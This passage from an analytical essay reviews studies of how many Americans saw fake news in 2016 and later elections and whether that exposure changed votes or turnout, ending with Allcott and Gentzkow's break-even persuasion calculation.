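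Grinberg and colleagues sorted fake news sites into three classes. "Black" sites published almost nothing but fabrications and came mostly from lists by journalists, fact-checkers and other researchers. The team drew the other two classes from sites that Snopes had found publishing false claims. A site was "red" if its falsehoods clearly reflected a flawed editorial process and "orange" if the raters were less sure. Two raters working separately agreed on whether a site was fake 83% of the time, and discussed the sites they disagreed on.

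The study is the source of three percentages that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | Links to all three classes of site, as a share of all political links in everybody's feeds added together |
| 1.18% | Links to all three classes of site in the average person's feed, leaving out the most extreme accounts |
| 0.7% | Links to black sites only, as a share of all political links in everybody's feeds added together |

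The first figure is much higher than the second because a few people had very large feeds with a high share of fake news. Suppose that 99 people each have 1,000 political links in their feeds, 1% of them fake, and one more person has 20,000, 20% of them fake. Across all the feeds, 4,990 of the 119,000 links are fake, or 4.2%. But the share is only 1% for 99 of the 100 people, and the other person has 80% of all the exposures to fake news.

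About 160 accounts, 1% of the panel, received 80% of the potential exposures to fake news sites. The median account in this group had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, compared with 49 for the median panel member. Reading 4,700 links at five seconds each would take six and a half hours, so nobody reads them all. The 80% therefore measures what appeared in people's feeds, and actual views were probably less concentrated.

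Sharing was even more concentrated, with 0.1% of the panel responsible for about 80% of the shares from fake news sites. The heaviest sharers typically tweeted 71 times a day, and Grinberg and colleagues think many of them were probably partly automated accounts run by real people.

Seven sites accounted for more than half of all exposures to fake news: The Daily Caller, The Gateway Pundit, Truthfeed, InfoWars, The Real Strategy, Zero Hedge and Conservative Tribune. None of them is in the black class or is a site behind the famous hoaxes, such as WTOE 5 News or the Denver Guardian. If "fake news" should mean invented stories, the 0.7% figure is more relevant than the 5.0%. It leaves out the invented stories that red and orange sites published, but it suggests that dedicated hoax sites were a small part of political Twitter.

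After excluding extreme accounts, Grinberg and colleagues found an average of 204 potential exposures per person in the last month of the campaign. Earlier research suggested that Twitter users see perhaps 5% of what the accounts they follow post. If so, the average voter on Twitter saw about ten links to fake news sites that month. The 5% figure is very rough, and it must vary a great deal between people who check Twitter weekly and people who have it open all day.

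As on the web, exposure was lopsided. Fake news sites supplied at least 5% of the political links for 16.3% of people on the right, compared with 2.5% of people on the left. Older people and people who followed more politics had more fake news in their feeds. Voters in swing states also had slightly more, but the difference was less than one percentage point and didn't hold consistently across political groups, so there is little evidence here that fake news was especially common where the election was close.

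The share of fake news in the panel's feeds rose in the final weeks of the campaign and peaked at over 8% of political links. This timing gives the claim about 2016 a little more support. But mainstream outlets supplied most of the political links in every group's feeds, including those of the extreme right, where they supplied 72%.

### Fake news in the whole media diet

All these percentages compare fake news with other online news or political links, but many Americans read hardly any news online and get their news from television instead. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) covers television, computers and phones. It combines data from January 2016 to December 2018 from a Nielsen panel of about 100,000 television viewers and a Comscore panel that tracked time spent online.

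The average American spent 460 minutes a day on media, about 400 of them on content unrelated to news. Television news took up 54 minutes and online news 9.7. Fake news made up 0.15% of total media time, or about 41 seconds a day. This estimate is based on a generous definition of fake news that covered 98 sites, including openly partisan ones such as Breitbart.

Those 41 seconds are about 1% of the time people spent on all news and about 7% of the time they spent on online news. The 7% is close to the 5.9% that Guess and colleagues found. The 1% and 6% figures, which people sometimes quote against each other, reflect a similar amount of reading. They differ mainly because the 1% is a share of a total that includes television.

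Allen and colleagues also tried to include headlines people saw on social media without clicking. They had no record of these, so they assumed people saw fake headlines in the same proportion as they clicked on them. For example, if 2% of the links people followed from Facebook went to fake news sites, they would count 2% of all the time spent on Facebook as exposure to fake news. This assumption is reasonable, but the estimate could be far off if people scrolled past far more hoaxes than they opened. The estimate also leaves out false claims posted as plain text or images.

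Minutes are also an awkward unit here because a story's effect may not depend on how long people spend on it. Reading that the Pope has endorsed Trump takes about three seconds, and someone who believes it may remember it for months, while an hour of local television news may have no bearing on anyone's vote. Allen and colleagues accept that fake news could have more effect per minute than other news, but they didn't try to measure effects.

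They suggest that ordinary news, or people avoiding the news, may contribute more to public misinformation than outright fakery does. The figures on time make this plausible. But the team classified television by programme and didn't check what the programmes said, so the figures don't measure how much false information viewers got from television.

The estimates of exposure for 2016 are easier to compare side by side:

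| Study | What it counts | Period | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow, shares | Visits to known false stories | Three months before the vote, with shares up to December | Up to 3 |
| Allcott and Gentzkow, traffic | Visits to 65 sites | One month | 0.64 |
| Allcott and Gentzkow, survey | Known false stories seen and remembered | Before the vote | 1.14 |
| Guess and colleagues, 2018 draft | Articles opened on 92 sites | 39 days | 5.45 |
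| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | Articles opened on 490 sites | 39 days | About 14 |
| Grinberg and colleagues | Links seen on Twitter to 300 sites, if people saw 5% of their feeds | One month | About 10 |

The averages range from less than one to about 14, mostly because the studies count different things. The average is between about one and three per adult for known false stories, and several times higher for everything on untrustworthy sites. The Twitter figure covers only Twitter users, and seeing a link in a feed is much weaker exposure than opening an article and reading it for a minute.

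### Later elections

Moore and colleagues repeated the browsing study for the 2020 election with 1,151 adults from the same YouGov panel. The share of adults who visited an untrustworthy site fell from 44.3% in 2016 to 26.2%, although the list of sites had grown from 490 to 1,796. The researchers had expected that the pandemic and the claims of a stolen election might increase exposure. People who did visit these sites averaged 23 visits, down from 32, and spent less time on each. The share of visits that came through Facebook fell from 15.1% to 5.6%.

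These figures may overstate the fall. The 2020 study included phones, where people mostly use apps that the tracking software can't monitor, and only 13% of people visited an untrustworthy site on a phone or tablet. On laptops and desktops, the only devices in the 2016 study, the 2020 figure was 34.2%. That is a drop of about a quarter from 44.3% in 2016, rather than two-fifths.

The decline came mainly from people with liberal reading habits. Among the tenth with the most conservative habits, about 85% visited an untrustworthy site in 2016, and the figure for 2020 was not significantly different.

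By 2024 the share had fallen again, to about 16%, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by a researcher from the 2020 study. Facebook then accounted for about 3% of visits. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, a study of 1,069 adults, reports that people who still visited such sites did so more often than before. Sites with AI-generated articles reached more people than in 2020 but made up a small part of the total.

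Most Americans have the opposite impression. In an April 2025 poll for Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites*, respondents were told the 2020 figure and asked to compare it with 2024. Of those respondents, 56% thought the share had risen, and only 8% thought it had fallen.

Nobody has established why measured exposure fell. Facebook began labelling and demoting false stories after 2016, but users also became less inclined to leave Facebook and other apps to read articles. If people now see the same claims in a video or a group chat, a study of website visits will show a decline in exposure that didn't happen. The later figures mainly show that exposure on the 2016 scale wasn't a fixed feature of American elections.

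### What a low average can hide

Most voters saw fewer fake news stories than the average of a few per adult, and a minority saw far more. In the browsing data, more than half of adults opened no article on an untrustworthy site in the weeks around the election, while the most conservative tenth opened about 90 each. Many people have taken the low average in these studies to mean that exposure was too small to matter, but almost no one's exposure was close to that average.

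The effect on the election depends on who was in that minority. In the most conservative tenth, 89% preferred Trump to Clinton. Someone in that group who read 90 hostile articles about Clinton was probably going to vote for Trump anyway, though the articles might have affected whether they voted at all. The concentration of exposure therefore weakens the claim about the election more than the low average does, because so much of the exposure went to people who were unlikely to change their choice of candidate.

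The remaining exposure was spread thinly over many people. If voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin resembled the national sample, about six million of the 13.9 million who voted there visited an untrustworthy site at least once. Trump won those states by a combined total of fewer than 78,000 votes. The exposure figures don't rule out an effect of that size, but they can't show that there was one, because most of the six million may have opened a single article and thought no more about it.

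An average over several weeks also hides when voters saw a story. The Denver Guardian's story about the dead FBI agent appeared in the last days of the campaign, when undecided voters had little time to learn that it was false. One such story on 6 November could matter more than five in September, but it would count for less in a monthly total.

The browsing and Twitter records also omit stories that spread by other routes. Trump's campaign manager repeated the hoax about the paid protester, and people tell their families and colleagues what they read. A voter who heard at work that an FBI agent had been murdered over Clinton's emails, and never looked it up, would appear in those records as having seen no fake news.

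## Testing whether exposure changed votes or turnout

A fabricated story could have helped Trump by moving a voter from Clinton to him, keeping a Clinton supporter at home, or bringing out a Trump supporter who would not otherwise have voted. A switch changes the margin by two votes, and each of the other responses by one. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.76 percentage points, so fake news decided that state if it made a net 0.38% of voters switch to him, or if it kept twice as many Clinton supporters at home. Researchers therefore have to detect an effect of well under one percentage point across all voters and separate it from everything else that made people like or dislike Clinton.

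### The experiment nobody ran

A randomised experiment would be the best way to test whether fake news changed votes or turnout. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the economists Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe describe the ideal version. Researchers would randomly assign voters in the same election to two isolated groups, then give both groups legitimate news and only one of them fake news. Without isolation, voters shown a hoax could pass it on to the other group.

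Nobody ran an experiment in 2016 to test whether exposure to fake news changed votes or turnout, because researchers would have had to lie to a large number of voters just before a real election. If the lies had affected voting, the experiment might have changed who won.

An experiment that removes stories from people's feeds is easier to defend than one that adds them. Before the 2020 election, Brown, Cisneros and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen users from a pool of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. A similar experiment on fake news in 2016 would have needed Facebook's help and a way to recognise the stories while they were still spreading, which a detector also has to do.

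A randomized experiment would also have had to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 percentage points on Trump's vote share, a simple comparison of two groups needs nearly 250,000 voters in each. Knowing whom each person preferred before the campaign might reduce the number needed to about a quarter of that. The main studies of individual American voters in 2016 had between 585 and about 8,500 people, and none assigned exposure at random.

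### Asking who believed the stories

The most widely cited evidence that fake news elected Trump comes from a survey by Richard Gunther, Paul Beck and Erik Nisbet at Ohio State University, who described their results in The Conversation. YouGov interviewed 1,600 Americans for them in December 2016, and they focused on 585 respondents who said they had voted for Barack Obama in 2012. Clinton would probably have won if she had kept all of Obama's voters, but only 77% of these respondents supported her. Another 10% voted for Trump, 4% chose minor parties and 8% didn't vote.

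The survey included three false statements. Among the Obama voters, 12% thought it definitely or probably true that Clinton was in very poor health because of a serious illness, 20% that she had approved weapons sales to Islamic jihadists, including ISIS, and 8% that the Pope had endorsed Trump. Clinton won the votes of 89% of those who believed none of the statements, 61% of those who believed one, and 17% of those who believed two or three.

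The last group, those who held two or more of the three beliefs, must have been small. Adding together the number of people who held each belief gives 40 for every 100 Obama voters, so at most 20 in 100 could have held two or more. That is at most 117 people, and probably far fewer.

Other things could explain the pattern, so Gunther and his colleagues used regression, which estimates how strongly one factor is associated with an outcome while holding others constant. Gender, race, age, education, ideology, party and dissatisfaction with the economy together accounted for 38% of the variation in who deserted Clinton, and belief in the three false statements accounted for another 14%. They then added "feeling thermometers", ratings of how warmly people felt towards each candidate. The link with the false statements became weaker but did not disappear. After all these adjustments, people who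 believed at least one statement were 3.3 times as likely to desert Clinton as people who believed none.

This is still hard to attribute to fake news, because dislike of Clinton could have caused both the vote and the belief. An Obama voter who had come to distrust her during 2016 might first hear from the interviewer in December that she was seriously ill, and call the claim probably true because it fit his opinion of her. Responses to the invented headlines in Allcott and Gentzkow's survey suggest that such answers are common.

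The vote could also have caused the belief. Gunther and his colleagues acknowledge that someone who deserted Clinton might afterwards accept a damaging claim about her to justify the decision. Guess and colleagues object, more basically, that a survey held after the election can't establish that people had even heard the claims before they voted. Those who had heard them did not necessarily get them from a fabricated article, because mainstream and partisan outlets spread all three claims.

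The best defence of the study is that it surveyed people who had backed Obama. They were not lifelong enemies of the Democrats, and the thermometer ratings were included to account for any who had since turned against Clinton. But the ratings are imprecise. Of two people who both rate Clinton at 30 out of 100, the one who believes that she armed ISIS probably dislikes her more than the rating shows, and the regression attributes the effect of that extra dislike to the false belief. The ratings can also cause the opposite error. If a hoax lost Clinton votes by making people dislike her, holding dislike constant removes part of the effect that the researchers were looking for. No adjustment to a single survey taken after the vote can solve both problems.

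A Daily Herald report put the implied loss at about 4% of Obama's 2012 voters. Clinton received about 6.6 million votes in the three pivotal states, and 4% of a group that size is more than 260,000 people, over three times Trump's combined margin there. If the estimate measured cause and effect, the loss would easily be large enough to change the result. In The Conversation, the three researchers wrote that fake news was very likely sufficient to influence the outcome. Beck was more careful in an interview quoted in Sunny 95's *OSU study*, and his statement fits their evidence better: "Whether it's large enough to really make a difference, we can't say."

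### Recording what people read before asking how they would vote

The browsing study that produced the 44.3% exposure figure avoids several of these problems. Guess and colleagues had a record of what people opened, so they didn't have to infer exposure from belief, and the visits they counted came before the survey answers. They compared visits to untrustworthy conservative websites between 7 and 21 October with whether people said they supported Trump in a survey that ran from 21 to 31 October, and with whether state records showed that they had voted.

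The researchers adjusted for whom these people had supported in July, as well as their age, education, political interest and the general slant of their online reading. For turnout, they also adjusted for whether people had voted in earlier elections. The analysis covered 1,715 people.

| Outcome | Difference for people who had visited a site | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Trump | 5 points higher | 1 point lower to 11 points higher |
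| Turnout | 4 points higher | 2 points lower to 10 points higher |

Neither difference is statistically significant, because both intervals include zero, but the intervals are far too wide to show that fake news had no effect. If a third of voters had visited such a site and the five-point difference were causal, the visits would have raised Trump's overall support by about 1.7 points, several times what he needed in any of the pivotal states. If the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, the visits would have reduced his support. Guess and colleagues conclude that they can confidently rule out only very large effects, of ten points or more on support and nine or more on turnout.

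Confounding remains possible too. The July survey sorted people into supporters of Trump, supporters of Clinton and everyone else. A person in the last group who was already drifting towards Trump would have been more likely both to read a pro-Trump site in October and to support him by the end of the month. The five-point difference would then overstate the effect of exposure. The dates could bias it the other way, because the October survey ended more than a week before the vote and missed any change of mind in the final days, when fake news was near its peak on Twitter and the Denver Guardian's story was circulating.

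### Following the same people through the campaign

Another way to account for people's prior attitudes is to compare their later answers with their earlier ones. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,496 American Twitter users in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. YouGov asked the users to rank the candidates in April 2016 and again at the end of October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected every post from the accounts these users followed, about 1.2 billion tweets over eight months. They searched the tweets for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans.

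The study covers a kind of deception related to fake news, because most of what those accounts posted was not fabricated news in the narrow sense. Its design still comes closer than any other to linking a record of voters' feeds with their votes in 2016.

Eady and colleagues scored each person who preferred Clinton in April and voted for Trump in November as +1, each person who moved the other way as −1, and everyone else as 0. A Republican who backed Trump throughout therefore adds nothing to the estimate of his gains, however many Russian tweets appeared in their feed. The researchers estimated how these scores varied with exposure, then used the result to simulate the vote with no exposure. The tweets' estimated effect was a loss for Trump of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. A broader measure, which also counted people who abandoned their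 candidate for a third party or stayed at home, gave a loss of about 0.4 points.

Eady and colleagues compare the top of this range, 0.78 points, with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly describe as his closest (Michigan was closer). Each switch from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.78-point gain would have moved the margin among Twitter users by 1.56 points. But only about 21% of adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.33 points. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three to win.

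This is stronger evidence against a decisive effect than the browsing study provides, although it covers only Russian accounts on one platform. Exposure was also concentrated in a small group, a problem that more participants of the same kind would not fix. About 15 people, 1% of the sample, had 70% of the exposures to Russian tweets, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Most of these people already preferred Trump and couldn't move any further towards him, so any change could only be away from him. This may be why the estimates are slightly negative. The study provides much less evidence about wavering Clinton supporters, because few of them saw many of the tweets.

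That concentration and the small number of tweets are both reasons to doubt that the tweets changed many votes. In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stayed the same about them, such as their upbringing, but not of things that changed between April and November. A voter who grew angry with Clinton in August might have begun following new accounts that retweeted the Russians. Eady and colleagues say that their estimates "cannot be confidently said to be causal". They also note that they know only which tweets were in people's feeds, not which ones people saw, and that their results do not cover Facebook, images and videos, or the hacking of Democrats' emails.

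### Advertisements that discouraged voting

The studies so far deal mainly with which candidate people chose. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people voted at all. It covered Facebook advertisements, not fabricated news articles, so its results can't directly support the claim about fake news. A detector trained on hoax stories would probably have missed these advertisements too. But the study is the most detailed test of whether deceptive material kept Americans from voting in 2016, and its striking figures need careful examination.

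Participants installed software that worked like an ad blocker but recorded advertisements instead of hiding them. It ran from 28 September to election day, and 10,441 of the users also completed a survey. Two companies then matched these people to state voter files, which show who voted. A missing record can mean either that a person did not vote or that the match failed. The researchers used a statistical method to fill in these gaps, so their turnout figures are partly estimates.

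To find the relevant advertisements, they built a dictionary of terms from known Russian examples. They used it to identify four types: calls to boycott the election, false information about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate of the viewer's own side. Because the last type depends on the viewer, an advertisement attacking Clinton could count as voter suppression when a Democrat saw it but not when a Republican did. Boycott calls were the most common type, according to a university news release by Barncard, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. Human coders agreed closely on the classifications, but that doesn't settle whether the last two types should count as voter suppression. A third-party advertisement may take a vote from Clinton without reducing turnout, and attacks on an opponent are ordinary campaigning.

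The team weighted the people who had seen none of these advertisements to match, as a group, those who had seen one on 35 characteristics, including party, race, income and past voting. After weighting, turnout was 65.89% among the exposed and 67.75% among the unexposed, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points.

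The result depends a good deal on the comparison group:

| People compared with those who saw a suppressive advertisement | Turnout of the exposed |
|---|---|
| Everyone who saw no suppressive advertisement | 1.86 points lower |
| People who saw only other political advertisements | Lower, but not significantly |
| People who saw no political advertisements at all | No significant difference |

The third comparison is the hardest to reconcile with the study's conclusion. If these advertisements kept people from voting, people who saw them should have voted less than people who saw no political advertising. Kim and colleagues found that turnout was higher among people who saw ordinary political advertisements. Some of the 1.86-point gap may therefore come from their higher turnout, either because the advertisements encouraged them to vote or because campaigns target likely voters. These comparisons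 are less precise because the groups are smaller, so they don't show that the effect was zero.

Kim and colleagues argue that exposure to an advertisement is free of self-selection because the advertiser chooses the viewer. But an advertiser trying to discourage voting has good reason to choose people already weakly committed to voting, and Facebook's interest categories depend on what users do on the site. If the 35 characteristics miss some of that weak commitment, the people exposed would have voted less even without the advertisements. To check for this, the researchers ran the same kind of test on turnout in 2012, before anyone could have seen the advertisements, and found no sign of a spurious effect. They also calculate that an unmeasured factor of plausible size is unlikely to explain the result. They still advise caution about cause and effect, and describe the average effect as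 small.

The much larger figures in news reports are for particular groups. Non-white people in "minority counties", where most residents are not white, received far more of the advertisements if they lived in a closely contested state. Kim and colleagues estimate that exposure in this group was associated with turnout 17.3 points lower. A second figure, 14.2 points, is the turnout gap between exposed members of this group and unexposed white people in mostly white counties of uncontested states. That gap includes any effect of the advertisements and of every other difference between the two populations, including a history of obstacles to voting.

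If the two figures come from the same model, they also imply that unexposed non-white people in the targeted counties voted at a rate about three points higher than white people in the comparison counties. That would be odd, because nationally white turnout was about 12 points higher than non-white turnout, according to census data that the article cites. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals for some groups are wide, though they say that analyzing each group separately gave similar and more precise results. An effect of 17 points from a few weeks of Facebook advertisements would be extraordinary, and results from such a narrow group are weak evidence for it.

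The claim that the advertisements led to "4.7 million fewer votes" is wrong because it applies the study's estimate to every adult in the United States. The figure is 1.9% of about 244.8 million adults, but 1.9 points is the estimated effect on people who saw such an advertisement, and the study's comparison depends mostly on many adults not having seen one. If 20% of adults saw one, the estimate would imply about 900,000 fewer votes. A media brief by Kim and colleagues nevertheless describes the 1.9% as an effect "across the population".

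The article also gives Clinton's national lead over Trump as 4.9 million votes, apparently by taking 2% of all adults instead of 2% of the votes cast. The official lead was under 2.9 million. Wisconsin Public Radio repeated the 4.9 million figure along with the estimate of lost votes, which made the supposed loss look almost as large as the lead.

A corrected effect could still matter. With an illustrative 20% exposure, the same calculation gives about 80,000 missing votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, close to Trump's combined margin there, although some of those people would have voted for Trump or a minor candidate. The larger doubt is whether the advertisements caused the 1.86-point difference at all. No published critique or replication seems to have appeared yet.

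### Natural experiments in Italy and the United States

When researchers can't assign exposure themselves, they sometimes look for a natural experiment, in which outside circumstances made some people more likely to be exposed than others. Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2023), in *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?*, found one in Trentino-South Tyrol, a region of northern Italy where some communities speak Italian and others German. Before the 2018 election, fabricated stories about Italian politics circulated in Italian. Few people in the region are fluent in both languages, so German speakers were much less likely to see the stories.

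The economists measured exposure in each municipality by counting local likes for Facebook pages that had spread fake news. They could not simply compare likes with votes, because people who already support populist parties may seek out such pages. Instead, they proceeded in two steps:

1. They used the share of Italian speakers in each municipality in 1971 to predict how many likes it would have in 2018.
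2. They tested whether municipalities with more predicted likes had a larger rise in populist voting between 2013 and 2018.

The language share is what economists call an instrument, a variable that can affect the outcome only by changing people's exposure. The fake news of 2018 could not have influenced which language people chose in 1971. Comparing changes in voting also removes any lasting political difference between the two communities.

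In the main estimate, each additional like brought populist parties 0.14 votes, where one vote means a vote for a party as populist as the right-wing Lega. The 292 municipalities had about 136,000 likes in total, so this implies roughly 19,000 votes, or about 28% of the growth in the populist score, which would be a large share for a single cause. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that fake news helped populist parties but can't explain most of their rise.

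This design deals with self-selection better than any of the studies of individual voters in 2016. But it is valid only if populist voting would have changed by the same amount in Italian-speaking and German-speaking places without fake news. Cantarella and colleagues can't check this against earlier elections, because one of the main populist parties did not exist in 2008 and another was not yet populist in the same way.

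Fake news may not explain why the populist vote grew in Italian-speaking areas. A radical-right party that appealed to German speakers ran in 2013 but not in 2018, and turnout in the most German-speaking areas fell from over 80% to slightly more than 50%. Either change could have held down the populist vote there, making its growth in Italian-speaking areas look like an effect of fake news. The researchers adjust for abstention, but this can't show how the party's supporters would have voted if it had run again.

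Their measure of populism is another complication. They score each party by the exclamation marks in its Facebook posts, giving more weight to posts with more likes and shares. Lega's score nearly tripled between the two elections, so a town with the same number of Lega voters in both years would appear to have become more populist. The Five Star Movement was the largest populist party, and its score fell, which would have the opposite effect. Cantarella and colleagues also check their results with other measures.

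The finding has also changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2019), reported that misinformation had a "negligible and non-significant effect" on the populist vote in the same region and election. A result that changes from negligible to a quarter of the growth probably depends heavily on choices in the analysis.

Even if the Italian estimate is right, it doesn't transfer easily to the United States. An Italian voter could move between several parties with similar views, whereas an American who switched from Clinton to Trump crossed the country's main political divide. The estimate also covers only places where language affected exposure.

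Cheng (2023), in *Does Fake News Affect Voting Behavior?*, tried a similar approach on the 2016 US election, using college football games as a source of chance variation in exposure. A big local game should take up people's feeds and evenings, so they pay less attention to a hoax that breaks at the same time. Cheng compared counties near such games with others, measured interest in pro-Trump hoaxes through Google searches, and adjusted for how each county had voted in the previous four presidential elections.

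Counties near a game had fewer searches for the hoaxes and gave Trump a smaller margin. Combining the two results, Cheng estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in searches increased Trump's margin over Clinton by about 8 to 11 percentage points. If everyone affected would otherwise have voted for Clinton, 4% to 6% of voters switched to Trump.

Those numbers are implausible, or at least unreliable. Only 18 counties hosted a big game, and the games had a fairly weak relationship with searches. With an instrument this weak, the usual margins of error are misleading. In the version that has the most adjustments and includes neighbouring counties, an interval designed for weak instruments runs from a 10-point loss for Trump to a 28-point gain. The results also imply that being near a football game reduced Trump's margin by three or four points, which is a large effect for a few days of distraction.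 It seems more likely that these counties differed from others in some way that the adjustments missed. The estimates for turnout were too imprecise to be useful.

Cheng also cites a simpler comparison by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018), which grouped voters by how likely they were to use the internet. Compared with earlier Republican candidates, Trump did especially well among those least likely to use it. This is hard to reconcile with online hoaxes being a main source of his support, but an effect on a few tens of thousands of votes in three states would be too small to show up in this comparison.

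## Calculating how persuasive the stories would have had to be

None of these studies can measure an effect as small as the one that would have changed the result. Researchers can instead work backwards from Trump's margin of victory and the number of fake stories voters saw to calculate how persuasive each story would have needed to be. They can then compare the answer with what is known about other attempts to persuade voters, though this can't show whether fake news elected Trump.

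### The break-even formula

The calculation needs three quantities:

- **e**, the net number of stories seen per adult (pro-Trump stories minus pro-Clinton stories)
- **f**, the persuasion rate, or the chance that one exposure wins a vote for Trump from someone who would not otherwise have voted for him
- **s**, the share of adults who could be moved

Multiplying e × f × s gives the share of adults whose behaviour changed. If all these people switched from Clinton to Trump, that share only has to reach half the margin, because each switch takes a vote from Clinton and gives one to Trump. If they were Clinton supporters who stayed home, it has to reach the whole margin.

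Trump's margin in Wisconsin, the largest of the three, was 0.76% of the votes cast but 0.51% of all adults, since about a third of adults didn't vote. Suppose that each adult saw one net pro-Trump story and that only Clinton's supporters, about 27% of adults, could be moved. To reverse the result, a story would have had to persuade about 1% of those supporters to switch their votes (0.255 / 27) or about 2% to stay at home.

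### Where the figure of 36 advertisements came from

In their January 2017 working paper, Allcott and Gentzkow allowed for two kinds of people who could be moved: Clinton's voters, who made up 26.6% of adults, and the 48.0% of adults who didn't vote or chose a minor candidate. The calculation then has four steps:

1. According to their survey, the average adult saw and remembered 0.92 pro-Trump stories and 0.23 pro-Clinton stories, so e is 0.69.
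2. Counting Clinton's voters twice and the others once gives 0.480 + 2 × 0.266 = 1.012.
3. The margin to overcome is 0.0051 (0.51% of adults).
4. The required persuasion rate is 0.0051 / (0.69 × 1.012), or about 0.0073.

Each exposure would therefore have had to win over 0.73%, or about one in 137, of the people who saw a story and would not otherwise have voted for Trump.

To judge whether that is a lot, Allcott and Gentzkow compared it with television advertising. They used an early version of *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018), which found that ten extra advertisements per adult moved the margin by 0.175 percentage points. They converted this into a persuasion rate of 0.0002 per advertisement. At that rate, a fake story would have had to be as persuasive as 36 advertisements. They had rounded the rate up from a little under 0.00018, and the unrounded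 rate gives about 41 advertisements.

The number 36 appeared in the working paper's abstract and soon spread. Chicago Booth Review's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?* (2017) used it as the main reason to doubt the claim. But the journal article Allcott and Gentzkow published that spring doesn't include it. They estimate in the article that if one story was about as persuasive as one television advertisement, the stories in their database changed vote shares by "hundredths of a percentage point". In Wisconsin that would be about 600 votes, against a margin of 22,748. They "do not provide an assessment" of whether fake news was pivotal.

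The two versions use much the same arithmetic but leave different impressions. Nobody expects one article to be as persuasive as 36 advertisements, so the working paper's figure makes the claim sound false. Changing one mind in 137 sounds much more plausible. The figure of 36 is large mainly because a single television advertisement persuades so few people.

### Changing the assumptions one at a time

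Allcott and Gentzkow recalculated the result under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Net stories per adult | Required persuasion rate | Equivalent in TV advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.69 | 0.73% | 36 |
| People remembered 75% of the stories they saw | 0.91 | 0.55% | 27 |
| People remembered 50% | 1.37 | 0.36% | 18 |
| The database missed a third of all shares | 1.03 | 0.49% | 24 |
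| Each Facebook share led to 20 views | 1.85 | 0.27% | 13 |
| Only stories that people believed count | 0.53 | 0.94% | 47 |
| Clinton's voters saw fewer pro-Trump and more pro-Clinton stories | 0.10 for Clinton's voters, 0.69 for others | 1.3% | 66 |

The lowest figure, 13 advertisements, comes from replacing the survey estimate with the highest plausible number of views per share. The working paper also gives a figure of 14 advertisements if the database missed half of all shares. That figure seems to be a mistake, because doubling 0.69 stories gives 1.38, or about 18 advertisements.

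**Forgotten and missing stories** both make true exposure higher than the survey suggests, so each story needs to be less persuasive. Thirteen advertisements isn't a firm lower limit either. In the browsing records from the early draft by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, the average adult opened 5.00 articles on pro-Trump fake news sites and 0.45 on pro-Clinton ones. If 55% of those articles were false, the average adult opened about 2.5 false pro-Trump articles, net of pro-Clinton ones, and the required persuasion rate falls to 0.2%, or ten advertisements. Counting headlines that people scrolled past would lower it further, although a headline glanced at and forgotten probably persuades less than an article read.

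Allcott and Gentzkow point out that a papal endorsement of Trump would be far more surprising than anything in a typical campaign advertisement, and so should move a rational voter more. This is a good reason to think that some hoaxes were as persuasive as many advertisements. But surprising claims are also harder to believe. If half the people who saw a story believed it, and only believers could be moved, the story would have had to persuade about 1.5% of the believers. The 47 in the table already uses a high estimate of how many people saw and believed the average story. The survey's own estimate, after subtracting false memories, was slightly below zero, so the calculation uses the top of the confidence interval.

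The main estimate assumes that Clinton's voters saw as many pro-Trump stories as everyone else. The last row of the table instead assumes, based on a study of how liberals encounter conservative news on Facebook, that they saw 49% of the average number of pro-Trump stories and 150% of the average number of pro-Clinton ones. Their net exposure then falls to about a seventh of the average, and most of the effect has to come from people who would otherwise not have voted or would have chosen a minor candidate. This row is probably more accurate than the first, because Clinton's supporters in the browsing records read very little from untrustworthy conservative sites.

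The formula counts one person reading 69 stories the same as 69 people reading one each, which overstates the effect on heavy readers because each person has only one vote to change. If each story independently has a 0.73% chance of persuading someone, 69 stories persuade about 40% of the people who read them all, compared with the 50% the formula gives. The share is probably even lower, because someone unmoved by the first 20 stories is likely to be unmoved by the next 49.

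Allcott and Gentzkow assumed that fake news had the same effect everywhere, so they needed only the largest of the three states' margins. If we calculate each state separately and keep the other inputs unchanged, one story would have had to be as persuasive as about 10 advertisements in Michigan, 31 in Pennsylvania and 36 in Wisconsin. Heavier exposure in Wisconsin alone would barely strengthen the claim that fake news decided the election. If voters there saw twice the national average, Wisconsin's figure would fall to 18, but Pennsylvania's would still be 31. The stories would have had to be unusually common in both states, and the Twitter data showed little sign of a consistent difference between swing states and other states.

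Adjusting for higher exposure lowers the required persuasion rate, while adjusting for who was exposed raises it by a similar amount. A required rate between 0.2% and 1.5% per story seems reasonable. The rate a story could actually achieve is even more uncertain.

### Are television advertisements a good comparison?

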